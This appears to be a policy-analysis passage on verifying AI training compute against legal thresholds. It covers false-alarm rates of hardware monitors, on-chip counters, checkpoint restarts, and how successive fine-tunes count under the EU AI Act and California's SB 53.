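It could do so by running the screen on past cases it has already checked and found honest. If the screen produces no false alarms in n honest cases, the authority can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 honest cases with no false alarms. If only a handful of companies train frontier models, as Seferis and Fist assume, it will never have that many cases at the frontier. It would have to test the screen on smaller developers and hope that the result also holds at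 the frontier.

### False alarms per window, per day and per customer

A false-alarm rate also means little unless it is clear what unit it applies to. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the 1% rate applied to five-minute recordings. A day contains 288 such recordings, so a meter that raised an alarm after any one suspicious recording would average nearly three false alarms a day at an honest site. If the errors were independent, about 94% of days at an honest site would include at least one. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also assess a whole day of observation together, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

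Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested continuous monitoring on real hardware. He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip did the work its operator had declared, inference and idling. A statistical model trained on these recordings flagged any five-second window that looked different. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the chip was generating text and 0.1% of idle ones.

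The monitor advanced one second at a time, so at those rates it would wrongly flag between about 30 and 190 windows in 8.8 hours of declared work. But Kimpson set it to raise an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows were flagged, and it raised only one. It also detected all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among the inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 1,000 chips would have more than 2,700 false alarms a day unless the operator combined the signals before reacting. The rate is uncertain because it rests on a single event. A true average anywhere from one alarm every 100 minutes to one every 350 hours would fit the observation.

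Kimpson also shows how an inspector's mistake can make an honest operator look guilty. When he left idling out of the model's training recordings, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. He describes an operator that declares everything while the inspectors record only part of it: "Nobody cheats, yet the reference is incomplete." This failure is at least obvious, because an inspector who sees an alarm that never stops has reason to suspect the recordings before suspecting the operator.

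### What a secure chip can count

Ansari describes three ways to build chips that might do the counting themselves under a treaty. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters that H100 chips already contain, which track operations, memory access, power and traffic between chips. Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the owner can reach them through the chip's firmware, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the readings.

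Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and stops part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places a separate processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This guarantee processor monitors all instructions and data going in and out, so it can count operations without double-counting. It can also record hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, to show what data a developer used. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys.

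None of these devices can determine whether computation counts towards a legal threshold unless it is given a rule for deciding. To exclude an abandoned experiment, the device would have to trace the checkpoint hashes from the final model back to the beginning and confirm that no weights from the experiment appear in the chain. It would also have to combine its records with those of every other chip that took part.

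### Yes, no and unresolved

The guarantee processor could give an inspector detailed records, but developers have good reasons to want it to disclose less. Even an exact compute total reveals a secret, because an inspector who also knows the number of parameters can work out how many tokens the developer used. A yes-or-no answer about the threshold shows only whether the developer is above it. This protects the total only if the number of questions is limited, because an inspector who could ask about a series of thresholds would soon narrow it down.

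Giving the inspector only a yes-or-no answer protects the developer's secrets, but it also withholds evidence that could clear the developer. In the worked count, the developer's lineage total was 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while its hardware meter showed 1.18 × 10^25. If the chip compares the meter reading with a limit of 10^25, it reports a violation, and the inspector never sees the log of the abandoned branch, which would show that the developer complied. If the chip instead leaves out whatever the developer labels as an experiment, it reports compliance, but that answer is only as reliable as the developer's labels.

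A third output, "unresolved", would avoid this forced choice. The device would keep two totals. The lower one, L, contains only computation that it can trace to the final weights. The upper one, U, contains everything that might belong to the model. With a threshold T, the output is then

- compliant, if U is no higher than T
- over the limit, if L is higher than T
- unresolved, in all other cases.

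For the developer in the example, L is 9.5 × 10^24 and U is 1.18 × 10^25. The threshold lies between them, so the output is "unresolved", which accurately reflects the information on the chip. The same output would suit Kimpson's monitor when the recordings omit part of the declared work, because an alarm then shows that the inspector lacks a valid comparison. It would also suit a chip that lost its records in a power failure.

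Evaders could aim for "unresolved" by keeping poor records and hoping that nobody pursued the matter, so the result can't count as a pass. The developer should have to supply the missing information within a fixed time, and an authority should look more closely at a developer whose chips return "unresolved" far more often than those of comparable companies. The result also gives up a little secrecy, because it suggests that a total may be near the threshold. Most honest developers would probably accept that to avoid being reported as violators.

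Seferis and Fist use a middle category when they sort individual workloads, but not when they classify customers, whom they label either "benign" or "to-be-inspected". A provider could add a middle category for customers by separating those whose linked workloads demonstrably exceed the threshold from those who exceed it only if unconfirmed links are real. Most of the false flags caused by adding up unrelated successive jobs would move into the second group.

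### The technology in late 2026

Nobody can yet buy a chip that produces such verdicts. In his April 2026 survey, Ansari classes on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. He also cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that sufficiently widespread use would take another four years. If chipmakers started now, an authority could expect broad coverage between about 2032 and 2034.

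H100 chips can already run work in a protected environment and produce a signed report about it. According to the sources in Ansari's survey, this didn't yet work across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support it. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, so a signed report from one of them doesn't establish how much computation went into a model. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier depends on similar protection. When the operator owns the hardware, the readings are useful only if a secure device collects and signs them and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software.

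Researchers have made more progress with equipment that limits or observes chips from outside. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a working prototype that caps the network speed between AI chips, so that they can serve users but can't take part in a large training run. The paper presents the prototype as a minimal version for others to develop. Such a cap avoids the problem of interpreting a count, but it only suits data centres that have promised not to train large models.

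Kimpson's current probe has been tested on real hardware, but only on one chip running a 168-million-parameter model, more than two thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. The building-level meter has worked only in simulation. An authority that has to judge a case in the next few years will therefore rely mainly on cloud companies' records and on what the developer is willing to show it.

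## Judging a run that stops and resumes

An authority will often find in those records that one job ended and a later job continued from its weights. Every large training run produces this pattern, and so would a run that a developer split to stay under a threshold.

### What a checkpoint holds

To resume a run as if it had never stopped, the training software needs everything that affects the next step, so a checkpoint contains more than the weights. The largest part is usually the optimiser state, a set of running averages that determine how far the next update moves each parameter. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the state of a common optimiser takes up six times as much memory as the weights. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so at that ratio a full checkpoint would take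 up between five and six terabytes.

The other items are tiny. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the current step number. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and developers usually plan in advance how it will change. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta raised the rate for Llama 3.1 405B over the first 8,000 steps, then lowered it along a curve planned for 1,200,000 steps. If the software lost the step number halfway through, it would restart the schedule and make updates of the wrong size.

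The checkpoint also records the position in the training data, so the resumed run doesn't skip or repeat text. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that saves this position at every step and the much larger weights and optimiser state every 100 steps.

After a failure, the software finds the faulty machine, brings in a replacement and reconnects the chips. It then loads the latest checkpoint and continues from there. If it saved at step 5,000 and a chip failed at step 5,060, it must repeat those 60 steps.

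### How often large runs stop

In most large runs all the chips work in step, so one failure stops the whole run. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a typical figure of one failure per chip every 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or roughly ten years of continuous use. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements showing that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of chips. If each chip fails once per 80,000 hours, a cluster of 16,384 chips would have a chip failure about every five hours, and networks, disks and software fail too.

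Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 chips. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or for changes to settings and data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Faulty chips caused 148, chip memory 72 and software bugs 54. In later reports, the average time between interruptions ranges from 12 hours on 9,600 chips to an estimated 18 minutes on 100,000.

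| Training job | Chips | Stops | Average gap | Source |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | up to 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | 2.8 hours | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Model with over 70 billion parameters, ByteDance | 9,600 | 175 in three months | 12 hours | Wan and colleagues |
| Model with over 200 billion parameters, ByteDance | 9,600 | 125 in one month | 6 hours | Wan and colleagues |
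| Production job, ByteDance | 1,000 | 28 runs in 10 days | 9 hours | Wan and colleagues |
| Recurring job, Meta | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 2.6 hours, at eight chips per server | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Largest clusters, Meta | 100,000 | estimated rate | 18 minutes | Salpekar and colleagues |

An authority can't use these figures to set a normal rate of stops and hold developers to it. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, Meta's experience with Llama would predict about five unexpected stops in ten days on 1,000 chips. ByteDance had 28 runs in that time, because its engineers also kept stopping the job to change the training method. At 100,000 chips, the same calculation predicts a failure every 30 minutes, but Meta reports one every 18 minutes.

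### How often to save

A developer that saves too often wastes time on saving, and one that saves too rarely has to repeat a lot of work after each failure. The Young-Daly formula gives the best compromise. Let s be the time a save takes, m the average time between failures and t the interval between saves. Saving takes up a share s/t of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway through an interval, so each one costs t/2 of repeated work, or a share t/(2m). The total loss is

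s/t + t/(2m)

Its derivative with respect to t is −s/t² + 1/(2m), which is zero when

t = √(2 × s × m)

With one failure every 3.1 hours (186 minutes) and an illustrative save time of one minute, t is √372, or about 19 minutes.

The formula leaves out the time needed to restart. *SPARe* gives a version for clusters where restarts account for most of the lost time, in which the best interval between saves is s + √(s² + 2s(m + r)), where r is the restart time. With a failure every 18 minutes (m), a one-minute save (s) and the ten-minute restart that Salpekar and colleagues measured (r), the best interval is about 8.5 minutes, compared with 6 from the simpler formula.

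Newer systems save in the background. Wan and colleagues' system pauses training for 0.02 seconds per save on a cluster of more than 16,000 chips, and can save after every step while slowing training by less than 1%. The saved copies go to the memory and disks of the training machines, so an outsider watching for large transfers to remote storage won't see them.

An authority can use the formula to check how much repeated work a developer claims. In the 19-minute example, repeated steps take up t/(2m) of the time, or about 5%. Subtracting 5% from the hardware total for repeated steps is therefore believable, but a developer that wants to subtract 30% needs another explanation, such as a long stretch of training that it discarded.

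### Other ordinary reasons to stop

Developers also stop runs on purpose. Wan and colleagues found that manual restarts to change code or data made up 17.3% of incidents across all training jobs on ByteDance's platform over three months. Successive code changes made one of the 9,600-chip jobs 1.58 times as efficient as at the start. Engineers sometimes go back several steps at such a restart to check that the new code reproduces the old results exactly.

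Engineers may also return to an earlier point in training after a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. Repeating the same steps could produce the same spike, so they may skip the batch of data that caused it or change the settings. The steps they abandon become a small side branch of the run. How often this happens depends on the model. Meta saw few spikes with Llama 3.1 405B and never had to intervene.

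Some stops come with a change of hardware. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B first on 8,192 chips and later on 16,384. A developer that rents chips may also have to stop when its lease ends, or may move to a provider with newer or cheaper chips. Cloud companies sell spare capacity at a discount on the condition that they can take it back at short notice. *FailBench* (2026) mentions software built for this situation, which saves a checkpoint when the machine is about to be taken away.

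The tables from Meta and ByteDance have no category for expired leases or reclaimed chips, since both companies ran these jobs on their own clusters. An authority therefore can't use the tables to estimate how often an honest tenant changes providers.

### What a monitor sees

An interrupted run looks different to an outside observer depending on how much of the job has to restart. *MoFa* (2025) distinguishes recovery of a single process, a group of machines and the entire job. If a customer reserves a cluster for three months and restarts its own software on it, the provider may see one long rental with brief drops in power and traffic. If the customer submits a new job after each failure, the provider may record hundreds of workloads.

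If Meta had rented its chips and the provider had recorded a new workload after every interruption, the 54 days would appear as 467 workloads. At the speed Meta reports, and with the chips training 90% of the time, each workload would average about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the European threshold, although together they used about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. A small workload is therefore not evidence that anyone meant to keep it small. A speed limit would still pick out these workloads, because the cluster performed more than 6 × 10^18 operations per second whenever it was training.

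A run that stops and resumes matches what Seferis and Fist call sequential structuring, in which each workload starts from the partly trained weights of the one before. They consider it the most straightforward form of evasion because the technical details stay nearly the same and "only the logistics change". Their algorithm has no test for honest restarts.

A chip failure explains why a job stopped, but not why it resumed under another account. Take the two companies that each trained a model in four workloads of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. On 2,000 H100 chips, each workload would last about 43 days and, at Meta's failure rate, stop unexpectedly about 40 times. Each full run would stop about 160 times, but each company changed providers only three times. An authority can ignore the other stops and ask only about those three changes.

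Entire runs may also stop less often. Salpekar and colleagues describe a system that divides a cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group goes offline, and the others keep training. Once repaired, the group copies the current state from the others and rejoins at the next step. Most failures would then look from outside like a temporary dip in activity. A developer with such a system could still have good reasons to stop a run, but routine chip failures would be a less convincing explanation.

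### Records that help to explain a stop

The best failure log is one kept by someone other than the developer, such as the compute provider. If the provider replaced a faulty server or repaired a network switch, its maintenance records should show this. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, so a provider might be able to confirm most of a tenant's failures, though not a software bug in the tenant's code.

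Honest logs will also have gaps and mistakes. Nearly 10% of the incidents at ByteDance were jobs that hung, often without a clear error message. To save time, Wan and colleagues remove a whole group of suspect machines, even though usually only one or two are faulty. They also hold back less urgent code changes until the next failure, or for up to about 24 hours, so one stop can have two true causes. They record all such changes, and an authority could compare that record with the developer's account.

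However, a failure log that matches the stops doesn't show that a change of provider was innocent. On 2,000 chips at Meta's failure rate, an unexpected stop occurs about once a day, so whatever day a developer chose for the move, there would probably be a genuine failure close to it. The lease, the old provider's notice that it was reclaiming the chips, or the new provider's quote would be much better evidence of why the developer moved.

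The authority can also check where the breaks fall. If workload after workload ends just short of a reporting limit, the developer should have to explain why. But regular leases can produce the same pattern by accident. At 40% of peak speed, 950 H100 chips perform about 9.8 × 10^23 operations in 30 days, so if a company rented them by the month, each workload would stay just below a screening limit of 10^24. Coincidence would be a plausible explanation if the company had rented on those terms before anyone proposed the limit. Breaks far from a limit are even less informative, because a developer could evade a limit of 10^25 with workloads of 3 × 10^24 just as well as with workloads of 9.9 × 10^24.

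A declared run identity is a name or number that the developer gives to the authority and to every provider that hosts part of the run. It makes the workloads easy to add together, which an evader would want to prevent, so using one identity from the beginning is strong evidence against concealment. Different job names are much weaker evidence of intent, because engineers choose names for their own convenience unless a rule requires otherwise.

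If one job ended at step 300,000 and the next began there, they belong to the same run, whether or not the developer declared them. A job may start at an earlier step than the last one reached, since a run goes back after a failure or a rollback, but it should never start beyond the highest step that earlier jobs reached. If the records end at step 510,000 and resume at step 640,000, the run continued somewhere that the records don't cover. For most of Llama 3.1 405B's training, one step processed 16 million tokens, which takes about 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP. A gap of 130,000 such steps would mean about 5 × 10^24 FLOP of missing computation.

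The learning-rate schedule may also show how long the developer intended the run to be. Meta's schedule of 1,200,000 steps, at the batch sizes it used, corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens and 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who found that schedule in the first checkpoint would know, long before the run passed 10^25 FLOP, that the developer expected it to. Some schedules have no fixed end, and plans change, so the schedule is better used as a reason to ask about the developer's compute estimate than as proof that it made one.

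### What the records leave open

The evader's step numbers are unbroken too, because its model wouldn't train properly otherwise. They show that the four workloads form one run, which settles whether the computation counts towards the threshold, but not why the developer changed providers. A genuine short lease doesn't show why either, if the developer chose it over an available longer one because of the threshold. An authority would need evidence of how the company made the decision.

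Missing records are just as hard to interpret. The setup in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* saves a checkpoint every five to ten minutes and keeps the last three, so the saved history covers half an hour at most. Saving storage is a good reason to delete the rest. A run like Llama's that saved every 19 minutes for 54 days would produce about 4,000 checkpoints. At five to six terabytes each, they would take up about 23 petabytes, almost a tenth of the storage system Meta built for the training.

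A rule can avoid this problem by requiring developers to keep only the step number, the data position, the time and a hash of the checkpoint. Erben and colleagues ask providers to document their clusters, efficiency, training time and model architecture, and to keep logs of chip use for the whole training period. Those logs would show when a run stopped, but not which checkpoint it resumed from. Recording the four items at each restart would fill that gap and take only a few lines of text. Developers should also keep the full checkpoint whenever they move a run to another account or provider, since those moves are rare and the most likely to need explaining.

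### A counter carried with each checkpoint

A stronger remedy would be to store the run's identity and a counter of its cumulative computation in the checkpoint. The software would set the counter to zero when training of a new model began and, at each save, add the computation performed since the previous one. A job that resumed from the checkpoint at another provider would load the counter along with the weights and continue from that total. In the four-workload example, the last job would start at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would know that the run was about to cross the threshold.

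Such a counter handles repeated steps correctly without a special rule. Suppose the software saves at 4.00 × 10^24 FLOP, performs another 0.02 × 10^24 and then crashes. When it loads the checkpoint, the counter returns to 4.00 × 10^24, so the total excludes the lost work. A second counter, kept outside the checkpoint, would continue from 4.02 × 10^24 and include all the computation the chips had performed. The two figures could serve as the lower and upper totals in the three-way verdict described earlier.

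The counter should count tokens, not just steps. In Salpekar and colleagues' system, the amount of data per step varies because groups drop out and return. With one of ten groups offline, a step processes about 10% less data than usual, so counting it as a full step would overstate the total. The software also needs a rule for when developers average several checkpoints from the same run, as Meta did at the end of Llama's pre-training. Adding the checkpoints' counters together would count their shared history several times. Erben and colleagues would count only the computation added between one checkpoint and the next.

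The main weakness is that the developer can change a counter stored in an ordinary file. A provider could sign a statement of how many chip-hours each job used, and the authority could compare these statements with the counter. But the provider doesn't see which checkpoint the job loaded, so its signature wouldn't prove that the job's starting total was right. A secure chip could check both the chip-hours and the starting total, once chipmakers have built one that works across thousands of chips.

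The counter can also get lost for innocent reasons. Developers often load only the weights when they begin a new stage of training, and start with a fresh optimiser and step number zero. Converting a model to another file format may drop extra fields. Models trained before the rule have no counter and would need an estimated starting value. A missing counter is therefore a reason for an authority to ask for the model's history, but it isn't proof of concealment.

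Even with these weaknesses, a duty to keep the counter would make some cases easier to decide. Today an authority that finds two linked workloads under different accounts has to ask why the developer never mentioned the link. If the law required the developer to carry the total forward and report it, the authority could establish a breach from the records alone. It would need evidence of purpose only to decide whether the developer had been careless or had reset the counter deliberately.

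## Judging a series of fine-tunes and updates

A run that restarts after a crash still has the end point its developer planned. But developers also keep training a model after that point, often while customers are using it, and each round produces a new version. An authority then has to work out whether the rounds' total compute exceeds the threshold and, if so, when the developer knew it would.

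### The stages after pre-training

Most of the computation usually goes into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of general text. Later stages start from the weights that pre-training produced.

Continued pre-training repeats the original training process on more text, such as recent documents or text in a language that the first data covered poorly. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, to make the model more likely to give the better kind. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards successful attempts, such as a program that passes its tests.

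Erben and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute for AI did preference training on Tülu 405B. The developers ran a set of prompts through their own model and several outside ones, and another capable model scored the answers. They then paired useful answers with less useful ones and trained Tülu on the pairs. Only this last step changed Tülu's weights, and the earlier steps would look like inference to a cloud company.

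Developers have ordinary reasons to repeat these stages. Training data goes out of date, users find faults that the developer's own tests missed, customers ask for new abilities, and people discover ways to make the model give dangerous answers. The AI Act adds a legal reason, because it requires providers of models above the threshold to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks for as long as the model is in use. An authority that treated frequent updates as suspicious would sometimes penalise developers for following the law.

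### How much computation updates use

For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of pre-training. They had to guess the number of examples per step, since most developers don't publish how they divide computation between stages. They say that a year earlier they would probably not have predicted DeepSeek's 20% for R1.

Both figures describe older models, released in July 2024 and January 2025, and the change between them shows how quickly such a figure can go out of date. An authority judging a case in 2026 should ask the developer for the actual split rather than assume a typical one.

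Whether updates matter for a threshold depends on how much computation each one takes relative to pre-training. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4 × 10^24 below the European limit. If each update takes 1% of the original computation, the developer can release 66 updates and stay below the limit. DeepSeek's later training took 20% of its total computation, or about a quarter as much as pre-training. If each update takes a quarter, or 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the third one crosses the limit.

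| Version | Computation added (FLOP) | Share of the base | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 6.0 × 10^24 | | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| First update | 1.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Second update | 1.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Third update | 1.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 1.05 × 10^25 |

### When one developer makes every update

If the same developer does all the work, the base model and its three updates count as one model with one lifecycle under the European Commission's guidelines, so the developer goes over the limit at the third update.

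According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission's preliminary guidelines would have treated a modification by the original provider as a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Every update in the example uses 500 times that much compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the final guidelines, states that later development by the original provider never creates a new model.

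A developer can't easily remove an update from a model's lifecycle by calling it a new model. If the new model starts from existing weights, the guidelines count the computation used to produce those weights toward its total. To exclude that computation, the developer would have to start from random weights and give up the savings that made an update attractive.

The principle can also benefit a provider. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines extend this grace period to the model's entire lifecycle. A provider therefore has a reason to present a new model as an update of an old one. To check such a claim, the authority would need to know whether the new weights derive from the old ones.

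California's SB 53 gives the same result at its threshold of 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the threshold covers the original training together with later fine-tuning and other modifications. If every figure in the example is multiplied by ten, the third update takes the model past the threshold. The vetoed SB 1047 would probably not have covered the model, because it counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations, and the base model in the enlarged example used 6 × 10^25.

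### The proposal to ignore fine-tuning below 15%

A rule that counts every update requires developers to track many small ones. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) argue in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that this would be impractical. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pre-training.

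Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the computation used to train the original model. Developers would have to add their updates together, so they couldn't stay under 15% by dividing the work into smaller rounds. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote the proposal for President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked, but other rules could adopt it.

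The figure comes from a calculation about loss, which measures a model's prediction error on new text. Pistillo and Villalobos put the standard deviation of the loss at about 1%, so they look for an improvement of 2% to be 95% confident that it is real. They then use the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers derived from pre-training many models of different sizes. On their reading of it, loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.15. To reduce the loss by 2%, a developer must therefore multiply the computation by

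0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

This calculation is weak evidence about fine-tuning because it doesn't measure what happens when a developer fine-tunes a finished model with 14.4% more computation. The Chinchilla researchers trained models from scratch to find the best balance between model size and data. Fine-tuning leaves the size unchanged and uses data that engineers have chosen for a particular purpose.

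The result also depends on leaving out the Chinchilla law's constant for errors that no amount of training can remove. If, for example, that constant made up half of the loss, a 2% improvement overall would require a 4% improvement in the other half. The developer would then need about 31% more computation, rather than 14.4%.

Other evidence suggests that 15% is too high. Erben and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model with about 2% of the original computation raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1 to 1% of the original computation. They treat such cases as exceptions because fine-tuning rarely changes a model's general abilities. But an authority may care most about a particular ability, such as helping with a cyberattack.

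The 15% threshold is easier to defend as a way to save paperwork, but it can make the official total jump after a small update. Suppose a developer adds 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning to a base of 9.5 × 10^24. That is 14.7% of the base, so the official total stays at 9.5 × 10^24. A later safety fix of 10^23 FLOP would bring fine-tuning to 15.8%, so all the fine-tuning would count and the total would rise to 1.1 × 10^25. The developer would have a reason to delay the fix. The rough group estimate suggested earlier for minor operations would avoid the jump.

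In the worked example, the proposal makes no difference if one developer does all the work. The first update is already 25% of the base, so every update counts and the third one crosses the limit.

### When each update comes from a different company

Now suppose three companies make the updates in turn, each starting from the previous version. The final model is the same, and its lineage still contains 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, but the third company performed only 14% of that.

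Each company would become a provider only if its modification used more than a third of the original model's computation, the limit mentioned earlier. The European Commission expects a change that large to alter the model significantly, and considers it unreasonable to expect the original provider to foresee the new risks. The limit is relative because a given amount of new data takes more computation to process in a larger model. In its FAQ, the Commission says most fine-tuning will stay below the limit.

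A third of the base model's computation in the example is 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each company uses 1.5 × 10^24, so none of them becomes a provider by this measure. The guidelines don't specify whether the "original model" for the third company is the base or the version it received, but its update is below a third either way, at 25% of the base or 17% of the version it received. The guidelines also don't provide for adding together the computation used by successive companies. Together, the three updates use 75% as much computation as the base, and a model above 10^25 FLOP could reach the market without anyone having to notify the Commission.

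The same uncertainty affects an outside company that makes all three updates. If the authority adds the updates together, the company becomes a provider at the second one, when its own total reaches half of the base, but if the authority judges each update separately, the company never becomes one. Adding them is the sensible reading, because otherwise the company could choose its legal status by deciding where one update ends and the next begins.

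A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's computation faces a much lower limit. If the original is not a systemic-risk model, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^23 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^22. An update of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP is 45 times larger, so the company becomes a provider because it lacks the original model's figure. This gives companies a reason to ask for the figure, but it could also penalize an honest company whose supplier keeps it secret.

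Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal produces the opposite result. Their 15% applies to the model, whoever does the fine-tuning, and each update exceeds it even when measured against the larger version the company received. The third company's model is therefore over the limit. Erben and colleagues would also add the original training to the later work when companies share a model's development. They would require notification once the sum is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

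SB 53 is harder to apply to the chain. The law counts both the original training run and a developer's modifications to an earlier model, which suggests that the enlarged example produces a frontier model at the third update. But its definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power the person has used or intends to use. A court could read that as including inherited computation, or it could decide that the third company has no duties because it used only 1.5 × 10^25 operations of its own.

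| Rule | One developer makes all three updates | A different company makes each update |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's guidelines | Over the limit at the third update | Probably no company has to notify, if each knows the original computation |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal | Over the limit at the third update | The third company's model is over the limit |
| SB 53, with all figures ten times larger | Over the limit at the third update | The model is probably over the limit, but the third company's duties are unclear |

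Before applying the second column, an authority should check that the companies are really separate. Under the guidelines, work that another company does on behalf of the original provider is still part of the lifecycle of the provider's model. Contracts, common ownership and payments for chips can all show that a company is working on the provider's behalf. The guidelines also suggest asking who controls the weights, since a customer that fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service may never hold them.

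The one-third figure is also only indicative. The Commission's main concern is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and it could decide that a smaller update has done so. This gives some protection against a series of updates arranged to escape the rule, but it leaves an honest company less certain.

A legislator could close the gap by requiring each company to pass on the model's running compute total, and giving the duty to whichever company takes that total over the threshold. That company would know the final version best, but it might be a small firm that did 14% of the work and can't afford to evaluate a frontier model. The legislator would therefore probably need to exempt very small updates or require earlier companies to help.

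### When a crossing becomes foreseeable

In the one-developer case, the remaining question is when the duty to notify began. The two-week notification period can start when the provider learns that its model will meet the threshold. The European Commission interprets this broadly, so a provider may have to notify before training ends if it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold.

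The difference can be several weeks. Suppose the developer reserves chips for the third update on 1 September and starts training on 8 September. On 2,000 H100 chips at 40% of peak speed, the update takes about 22 days, and the total passes 10^25 FLOP after about 14 days, on 22 September. The developer knew the size of the update when it reserved the chips, so the two weeks ran from then and the deadline was 15 September, a week before the crossing. If the two weeks ran from the crossing, the deadline would be 6 October, after training had ended.

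Erben and colleagues explain why they would start the notification period when a developer commits its resources. Developers plan their infrastructure three to twelve months before a large pre-training run, choose an architecture one to three months before, and test it at smaller scales two to six weeks before. The developers' estimates improve at each stage, but they usually settle the configuration and commit the chips only in the last two weeks. An earlier notice would give the authority more time to prepare but would often be wrong, and a notice after training would come too late to prevent anything.

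Updates can make this timetable much shorter, because the architecture already exists and the developer may need fewer small-scale tests. Some developers may also move to continuous training, which has no separate runs to plan. For those cases, Erben and colleagues suggest counting time from when the developer commits to a training programme that it projects will exceed the threshold within a set period.

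The earliest possible date in the example is before pre-training, when providers must make an estimate that includes computation still to come. If the developer had already planned three updates of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, it should have estimated 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, not 6 × 10^24. It should then have notified the Commission within two weeks, even though the base model alone would never reach the threshold.

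Most plans are less definite. Suppose that after each release the developer has a 70% chance of going ahead with another update of the same size. Before the first update, the chance of making all three is about 34%. It rises to 49% after the first update and 70% after the second. The guidelines don't give a percentage for "reasonably likely". Under a standard of more likely than not, the duty would begin after the second update, even if the developer had not yet reserved any chips for the third. Under Erben and colleagues' standard of reasonable certainty, it would probably begin later, when the developer reserved those chips.

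Measurement error adds to the uncertainty, because the total in the example is only 5% above the threshold and the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A careful developer could honestly calculate 9.8 × 10^24 and see no reason to notify. The authority should therefore examine the developer's estimate from the time, and whether its assumptions were reasonable, before accusing the developer of missing the deadline.

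If a provider fails to notify the Commission by the deadline, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a provider that has won an exemption for a model above the threshold must notify the Commission again if an update substantially changes the facts behind that decision.

### Whether the updates were one plan

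Budgets are the most direct evidence of what a developer expected. If the budget for the base model reserved chip-hours for three later updates of a stated size, the developer could calculate the total compute from the start. A general computing budget shows much less, because the developer could have spent it on other models or on serving customers. The approval date also matters, because a budget approved after the second update can't show what the developer knew before the first.

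A product roadmap is usually weaker evidence because it may promise a new version every quarter without stating how much training each one needs. If each quarterly update added 1% of the base, the total would take more than 16 years to reach the threshold in the example. The authority would need to combine the roadmap with an engineering estimate or the size of earlier updates. If a developer has already made two updates of 25% each and its roadmap announces a third, the developer should recalculate its total.

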